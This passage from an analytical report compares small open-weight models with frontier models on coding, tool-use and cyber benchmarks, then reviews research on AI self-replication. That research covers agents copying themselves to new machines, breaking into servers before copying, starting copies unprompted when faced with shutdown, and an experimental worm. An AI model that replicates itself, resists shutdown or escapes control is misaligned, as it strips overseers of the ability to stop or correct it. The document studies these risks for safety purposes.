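The newer Qwen model gained most on the longest issues. It still trails Claude Opus 5 by 21 points there, compared with 8 on the shortest, but a model that is weaker at every length would be expected to show roughly that pattern. Opus's odds of solving an issue are about five times Qwen's in the two shorter groups and about four times in the longest. Muse Spark 1.2, a larger closed model with nearly the same total score as Qwen3.8 27B, did no better on long issues. The longest group has only 42 issues, so a five-point difference between two models there means little.

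### Command lines and other tools

Scores on command-line tasks have also risen quickly, as the Terminal-Bench results in the next table show. The February results come from Wizwand's *Terminal Capability Evaluation on Terminal-Bench 2.0* and the frontier result from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Terminus is the harness that the benchmark's creators supply.

| Model | Released | Version | Score (%) | Run by, harness |
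|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-T-14B | Feb 2026 | 2.0 | 20.2 | Wizwand's listing, harness not given |
| Nemotron-T-32B | Feb 2026 | 2.0 | 27.4 | Wizwand's listing, harness not given |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Apr 2026 | 2.0 | 51.5 | Vaughan's listing, harness not given |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Apr 2026 | 2.0 | 59.3 | Alibaba, Terminus 2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Apr 2026 | 2.1 | 63.4 | Alibaba, Terminus |
| Muse Glimmer | Aug 2026 | 2.1 | 51.7 | Meta, Terminus 2 |
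| Qwen3.8-27B | Aug 2026 | 2.1 | 73.0 | Alibaba, Terminus |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (frontier) | Jul 2026 | 2.1 | 85.8 | Vals AI, Terminus 2 |

GPT-5, the frontier model of August 2025, scored 35.2% on version 2.0 with Terminus 2, according to *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency*. Qwen3.6-27B scored 24 points higher eight months later. But Qwen's test allowed three hours per task and a machine with 32 processor cores, and tighter limits would probably have lowered the score. GPT-5 also scored higher, at 49.6%, with OpenAI's own harness instead of Terminus 2.

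Progress is harder to trace over time on tests with other kinds of tools, because few older small models have scores. On MCP Atlas, in which a model works with tools from many different services, Muse Glimmer scored 75.5%, Qwen3.6 27B 62.5% and Gemma 4 31B 54.2%. On τ³-Banking, a simulation of customer service at a bank, the same models scored 23.5%, 16.7% and 15.1%, respectively. A much larger model may do no better on the banking tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 24% for the full-size Inkling and 15% for Inkling Small, which needs a data-center card.

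Alibaba also reports a large gain on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for operating a desktop computer through its screen, from 63.9% for Qwen3.6-27B to 84.3% for Qwen3.8-27B. However, Meta reported 75.6% for the older model in its comparison, which would reduce the gain from 20 points to 9.

### Harder coding tests

The highest scores on SWE-bench Verified are suspect because some of its tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had such tests. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model that solved all the others but passed none of these would score about 84%. Qwen3.8 27B scored 86% and Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, so both must have passed some of the faulty tests. A model can do this by luck, or because it saw the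 project's real fix in its training data.

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a harder alternative. Its tasks come partly from private code and partly from public projects whose licenses discourage developers from using them as training data. When Scale AI ran all models with the same harness in 2025, Qwen3-32B solved 3.4% of the public tasks and GPT-5 solved 23.3%.

Alibaba reported 53.5% for Qwen3.6-27B by April 2026 and 61.7% for Qwen3.8-27B by August. Meta got 51.2% for Muse Glimmer in a run that LLM Reference's *Muse Glimmer* describes as internal. In vendors' figures, the best closed model in July was Claude Fable 5, at 80.0%. Alibaba corrected some faulty tasks and used different harnesses from Scale AI's, so part of the rise since 2025 comes from changes in testing. Those changes are unlikely to account for most of the increase from 3% to over 50%.

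Comparisons with frontier models are less reliable. According to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 has the best result in Scale AI's own standardized runs, at 61.5%. Alibaba's figure for its 27B model is slightly higher, but the two runs had different conditions. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51.5% on Scale AI's private tasks.

The gap between small and frontier models is widest on DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI's *DeepSWE*, the company Datacurve wrote the benchmark's 113 long tasks from scratch, so no project's history contains the solutions. Hand-written programs check what the finished software does rather than how the agent wrote it. The result for GPT-5.5 comes from CodeSOTA's *DeepSWE*.

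| Test | Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) | 70.0% | 86.0% | 82.6% |
| DeepSWE (Alibaba; CodeSOTA) | 13.3% | 42.2% | 70% |

Qwen3.8 27B scores higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 28 points lower on the newer DeepSWE. Alibaba used DeepSWE 1.1 with the Claude Code harness, while the public leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent. The exact gap is therefore uncertain, but one this large suggests that SWE-bench Verified overstates the ability of small models. Qwen3.8 27B also has the lowest score of the 32 models in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, where the highest is 79.0%.

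Size may not be the main reason small models do poorly on long tasks with tools. On CodeSOTA, two much larger open models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, score 24% and 8%. Small models share this weakness with large open ones, as they did on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index.

Even on DeepSWE, the score at 27 billion parameters tripled in four months. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, Alibaba reports that the share solved on the first attempt rose from 10.6% to 20.4%. Small models have thus improved on long tasks too, but they perform much worse on them than the best-known coding scores imply. Some of the rise may come from training on similar tasks, since both tests were available before Alibaba released the newer model.

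### Time horizons

The research nonprofit METR measures how well agents handle long tasks by estimating a time horizon. It pays skilled people to do many of its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon at a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, h describes how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long it can work unsupervised. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

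METR's results also suggest that long tasks are hard largely because more of them include something the agent can't do even with repeated attempts, rather than because slips accumulate. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of tasks and failed all six on another third. If random slips had given it an even chance on every run, only about 3% of tasks would have had six identical results. Scale AI saw a similar pattern in smaller models, which did moderately well on some software projects and failed almost completely on others.

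METR has not published a time horizon for any recent model known to fit on one consumer graphics card. Its original estimates include GPT-2, an open model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. The newer open models it lists include gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, which are all too large. The closest available estimate is Mozilla's fit to METR's data, reported by Tom's Hardware, which covers open models of any size. According to that fit, closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours in September 2026, and open models were about 4.4 months behind. Time horizons doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models.

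Those two rates can't both last, because open models would then overtake closed ones in about 11 months, even though many open models learn from the output of closed ones. METR also estimates faster growth at the frontier since 2023 than Mozilla does, with a doubling every 131 days, or 4.3 months.

Restricting models to one GPU added four and a half months to their lag on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts single-card models about nine months behind closed models. If time horizons double every 5.5 months, the horizon of single-card models in September 2026 would have been about a third of the frontier's, or roughly two and a half to four hours. With METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, it would have been two to three hours. These rough estimates are probably too high for a home computer, because they assume that small models are no further behind on long tasks than on the index as a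 whole, which the DeepSWE results contradict. They also ignore the losses in tool use that compression can cause.

### Cyber skills

Open models are further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open model on its index of cyber tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch estimated that open models were four months behind in general capability.

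GLM-5.3 is impractical to run at home. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, has 753 billion parameters, according to LLM Stats' *DeepSWE*. At four bits each, they take up about 377 GB, which would fill the memory of 12 RTX 5090 cards. If GLM-5.3 is about as large, and if being limited to one GPU sets models back as much in cybersecurity as it does in general, small models are about 11 months behind.

Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on versions that didn't yet include the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. Someone with a model that could do this on a home computer would avoid the hosting bill and any monitoring by the host.

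### Whether small models are enough for agents

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in a 2025 position paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, that small models are good enough for most of the work agents do. Agents typically call a model many times for narrow, repetitive jobs, such as filling in a function's arguments or summarizing a file. Small models can do these jobs faster and more cheaply, and developers can easily fine-tune them for one job. The team examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls.

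Qwen3.8 27B solved 90% of the software issues that should take a person less than 15 minutes. Meta offers Muse Glimmer for tasks such as scheduling and managing files, according to Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*.

Small models' cost advantage is less certain. In Vals AI's runs on hosted servers, Qwen3.8 27B cost $1.08 per software issue, compared with $1.29 for Claude Opus 5, and used nearly twice as many tokens as Opus. DeepSeek's much larger V4 Pro scored 96.4% at $0.10 per issue. Someone who already owns the hardware pays only for electricity. Alibaba warns that shortening Qwen's reasoning to save time can cause more failed attempts on long agent tasks and so take longer overall.

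Small models are also vulnerable to manipulation. AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack an agent through the material it works with. In a version of this test, attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer and 40.3% against Qwen3.6 27B. An agent that reads web pages for days without supervision could encounter many such attacks.

The NVIDIA team's argument is about the share of calls a small model can handle, but an agent on its own has to finish whole tasks. If a small model can handle 95% of the calls in a typical task, and the ones it can't handle occur at random, the chance that it can handle every call in a 100-call task is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The team proposes passing the hard calls to a larger model, which works well for a company with access to one. An agent confined to a home computer would have to find a way around the hard step or get access to a stronger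 model.

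## Self-replication experiments with small models

Self-replication would make an agent much harder to stop, because switching off the home computer it runs on would not stop a copy it had already started elsewhere. Since 2025, several teams have tested self-replication directly, often with small models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from 2025, divides replication into four capabilities. An agent has to obtain money or computing power, get its own weights, start running on new machines, and persist there without coming back under human control. An open-weight model can get its weights easily, but a closed model would have to steal them.

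The AI Security Institute tested seven frontier models and no small ones. On 15 of the 20 types of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in 6.7% of single attempts would meet it. The models were good at renting servers, but none got past a simulated identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The Institute treats failure on these component tasks as evidence that a model can't replicate itself, but it doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could combine them to replicate.

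Other teams have tested the whole replication process, but usually without the hardest parts. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier experiments for often ignoring persistence and the cost of computing power. Their benchmark doesn't require agents to pay for computing power either, because financial access is difficult to simulate.

### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

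In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University (2025) told 32 AI systems to start working copies of themselves on a second machine. Each system combined a different open-weight model with the same harness and had ten trials. The team supplied login details for the second machine but no copying instructions, and left out some of the necessary software. A trial succeeded if the model and its harness ran on the second machine and the copy answered a message.

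Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves at least once. Only eight of the models had more than 35 billion parameters, so at least three with 35 billion or fewer must have succeeded.

The paper reports that success rose from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. Size alone did not determine success, because Qwen2.5-32B also succeeded in 70% of its trials. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 30%, so the 10% figure may belong to Phi-4, the only other model of about that size. Ten trials are too few to rank the models precisely, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%.

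General ability seemed to matter as well. Only models that averaged more than 39 points on LiveBench, a benchmark of six general skills, succeeded. If that threshold is real, small models can cross it by improving at a fixed size. But a model with a 5% chance of success would fail all ten trials 60% of the time, so some of the models below 39 may have been able to succeed occasionally. The correlation between LiveBench score and success rate was 0.694, so general ability accounted for about half of the variation in success rate.

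One difference between the models that succeeded and those that didn't was how well they recovered from errors. The 12B Mistral Nemo, which failed every trial, overcame about half as large a share of its obstacles as the 123B Mistral Large did.

Two objections are that the agents had access to the second machine from the start and that they were following an instruction. Pan and colleagues reply that obtaining resources is a separate skill, and that people may well give an agent on their computer access to other devices for convenience. They gave the instruction because they were testing whether the models could replicate, and somebody with bad intentions could give the same instruction.

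### Copying without an instruction to do so

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave each agent a problem that extra copies of itself could solve, but did not tell it to make copies. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who analyzed the Hugging Face leaderboard.) Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of machines. In the first scenario, too many requests overloaded the service. In the second, an automated process gradually shut down its running copies. Each model had ten trials per scenario.

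Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B never started a copy. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size, started at least one copy in eight of ten trials under overload and in six of ten under threat of shutdown. Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, did so in seven of ten trials under overload and in all ten under threat of shutdown.

This was much easier than the task at Fudan, because the cluster's software carries out most of the steps once the agent gives the right command. The second scenario also had a harder step, because the agent could survive only by setting itself up as a new service outside the one being shut down. Small models almost always just added copies to the old service. Qwen3-32B was the only small model that ever succeeded, in one of its 20 trials, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in seven of ten with extended reasoning off.

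The results depend on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Llama 3.1 70B started copies under overload in seven of ten trials, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B started none. Yet Pan and colleagues found that the newer model completed 32% more of the steps towards replication when told to copy itself. It probably could have made copies in the overloaded cluster but tried something else. The improvement from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 may likewise come partly from a greater tendency to add copies.

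Zhang and colleagues defend their simplified scenarios by comparing them to crash tests, which are artificial but useful. They also argue that many individual developers run agents without the access controls a large company would have.

### Breaking in first

At Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, made the agent get into the second machine by itself. The team built a web application with one easily exploited weakness and no other defenses. The agent had to find the weakness, gain administrator access to the machine and then set up a working copy of a model there. These are the results for the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

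| Model | Runs | Gained administrator access | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 (36%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 (81%) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 (100%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |
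| GPT-5.4 | 36 | – | 12 (33%) |

Qwen3.6-27B made a working copy as often as GPT-5.4, which came out a month earlier. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the first frontier model in the test to reach that success rate, so the small model was about two months behind, a far shorter lag than on most benchmarks.

The comparison overstates the small model's relative performance, however. The Qwen models copied their own weights, while the closed models, which have no access to theirs, copied the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The Qwen agents also handed the copying to a second agent with an empty context, while the closed models did everything in one session. Such harness differences may explain an odd result for Claude Opus 4.5, which started a copy in 26 runs, but only six of those copies responded. All the copies that Qwen agents started on this target responded.

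Small models were much further behind at breaking in. Claude Opus 4 gained access in all 36 of its runs, while Qwen3.6-27B, released 11 months later, did so in 58%.

Of the two small Qwen3.6 models, the 35B-A3B broke in more often, but only 16% of its break-ins led to a working copy, compared with 57% for the 27B. The 27B uses about nine times as many parameters for each token, which may matter more for the long job of copying and installing than for finding an easy weakness. Air and colleagues say that failures late in the process usually came from running out of context or time, not from a lack of ability. Context and time would both be scarcer on a home computer.

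Leaving out refusals changes the comparison. Across all runs, including refusals, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27% and GPT-5.4 in only 15%, because GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Leaving them out still makes sense in a test of ability, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain to refuse less.

Air and colleagues also showed that a copy can make further copies. Given a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each machine had a different weakness. If every step had a one-in-three chance of success, as on the first target, a chain of three would succeed about 4% of the time. The demonstration proves that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

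Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might be far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real systems have more defenses and rarely expose login details as their targets did, but say that their main contribution is the copying stage and that AI systems are getting better at breaking in. They also used general-purpose harnesses and no special training, and either choice could have lowered the success rates.

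### Growth between generations of the same size

Both the cluster and Palisade experiments include pairs of small models from successive generations of the same family. The last column below gives the p-value from Fisher's exact test, which is the probability of a difference at least this unusual if the two models were equally likely to succeed.

| Test | Older model | Newer model | Months apart | Older | Newer | p |
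|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy under overload | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | 7 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.0007 |
| Copy under threat of shutdown | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | 7 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.01 |
| Copy under overload | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | 7 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.01 |
| Copy under threat of shutdown | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | 7 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.0001 |
| Gain administrator access | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2 | 9 of 25 | 25 of 31 | 0.001 |
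| Break in and make a working copy | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2 | 0 of 25 | 4 of 31 | 0.12 |

The newer model did better in every row, but the last difference could easily be due to chance. Together, the two models made 4 working copies in 56 runs. If both were equally good, the chance that all four would come from the newer model's 31 runs is

$$\frac{\binom{31}{4}}{\binom{56}{4}}=\frac{31{,}465}{367{,}290}\approx 0.086$$

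The test also counts outcomes at the other extreme that are no more likely than this one. The only such outcome, all four copies coming from the older model, has a probability of 0.034. The total probability is 0.12, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The increase in administrator access from 36% to 81% is much too large to be due to chance, and it may fully explain why the newer model made more copies. The older model gained access only nine times. If each of those break-ins had had the newer model's 16% chance of leading to a working copy, there would still have been a 21% chance of no copies at all. The results therefore don't show whether the newer model was also better at copying itself once it had access.

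Fisher's test doesn't rule out other causes. The Palisade team worded the task in many ways, and a different mix of wordings could have helped one of the models. In the cluster experiment, longer reasoning can't explain Qwen3-8B's lead over Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen3 models used their reasoning mode, which the Qwen2.5 models lack, but Qwen3-8B did no worse with reasoning off, making copies in nine of ten trials under overload and six of ten under threat of shutdown.

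### A worm that runs on one graphics card

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm around an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU. They released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines with common security weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines without human help. The most distant copies were seven generations removed from the original.

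Some of these copies were incomplete. Machines without a suitable graphics card ran only the agent software and relied on a model on another infected machine. These copies would stop working if they lost contact with every machine that had a model, so they don't meet Pan and colleagues' requirement that a copy be able to survive on its own.

Guan and colleagues started from the weaknesses of single-GPU models, which tend to repeat failed attempts, lose track of what they have found and write faulty code. They suspected that missing knowledge caused much of the poor performance in earlier tests, and built a harness that gave the model relevant information when it needed it. The worm used public information to exploit three vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training ended. This supports the idea that a small model can make up for limited factual memory by looking things up.

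The experiment also used a harness designed for this task and didn't compare an older model with a newer one, so the result is hard to interpret as growth in the models. It shows what a small model can do when experts have prepared the harness for it, which is more than it could do with a general-purpose one. A "single GPU" can also mean a data-center card with far more memory than a consumer card.

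### Writing a program that reproduces

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked each model to write a program that trains a tiny language model to reproduce the program's own text. Running that text then trains another tiny model, and so on. The task tests whether a model can write working software for training another model, with only an error report to help after each failure. Success doesn't mean that the model that wrote the program can copy itself, because only the tiny model is replicated.

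Hintze gave the self-replication task to seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters through an online service. Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B succeeded, and the other five failed. Of nine flagship models, five succeeded, two failed, and two never produced an attempt, because a content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and the other model was unavailable. Without those two, five of seven flagships succeeded, compared with two of seven smaller models. With so few models, even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

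One of the five that failed was Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, although it does much better than Qwen3.6 27B on most benchmarks. Each of these models had just one conversation with up to five attempts, which is too little to show that the newer model is worse at this. A model that succeeds in half of its conversations would fail a single one half the time. The result shows only that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee success on an unfamiliar task.

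Hintze also ran 18 models of up to 30 billion parameters locally in 4-bit form, and none succeeded. Those with up to 8 billion parameters had ten conversations each, so their failure is fairly convincing. Most of the larger models were older, such as Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B, and had one conversation each. Neither of the two small models that succeeded was tested in 4-bit form, so the experiment can't separate the effect of compression from that of the models' age.

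Hintze suggests that models small enough to run locally can't yet write the means to replicate themselves. This claim is too strong if "locally" includes a desktop PC with a good graphics card, which can hold a 4-bit version of either successful model. It is unknown whether the 4-bit versions would also succeed.

The study also measured the compute needed to reproduce a language model by training another on its output. Reproducing Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models available, this way would take about three days on an RTX 5090. On a set of benchmarks, the copy kept only about a third of the original's advantage over guessing. Copying the model's files is fast and loses nothing, so it would be a far better way for an agent to preserve itself.

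### From a data center to a household

The experiments at Fudan, Palisade and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhang and colleagues work, all used data-center cards with 80 GB of memory. Air and colleagues argue that their result could be achieved on consumer hardware, because both of their Qwen3.6 models are below Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion parameters for an RTX 5090. But that limit assumes models are compressed to about four bits per parameter, and they didn't test compressed models. Compression can weaken tool use, and a consumer card also has less memory for context, which the Palisade agents often ran out of.

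Qwen3-8B's results in the cluster are easier to transfer to a home computer because its 16-bit weights take up about 16 GB and fit on a 24 GB card without compression. But it managed only the simplest form of copying and never escaped from the service that was shutting down.

A small model's files are quick to transfer. The 18 GB version of a 27B model would take two hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. But the receiving machine also needs a suitable graphics card. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that have one, are online and are easy to break into is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. Their agents did not have to search for a target because they always knew its address.

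Renting a machine would avoid the search but cost money. Air and colleagues put the price of a single A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent would have to earn about $720 to $1,440 a month to keep one copy running. None of these experiments tested whether a small model can earn money. The AI Security Institute tested ways of obtaining money, but only with frontier models, which had some success persuading simulated people to hand it over.

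The experiments were also too short to show whether copies could survive for weeks. Pan and colleagues stopped each trial after two hours at most, and the longest experiment, the worm, ran for seven days. A group of copies can last only if each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. That takes more than three attempts per copy if one in three succeeds, and about eight at Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's 13% success rate. The success rate would be lower against well-defended machines, and the time available would probably be shorter.

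Someone who wanted to spread such an agent could supply much of what the experiments left out, including money, a list of targets and a specialized harness. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about an AI acting on its own. Air and colleagues consider both possibilities and note that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations by the end of 2025.
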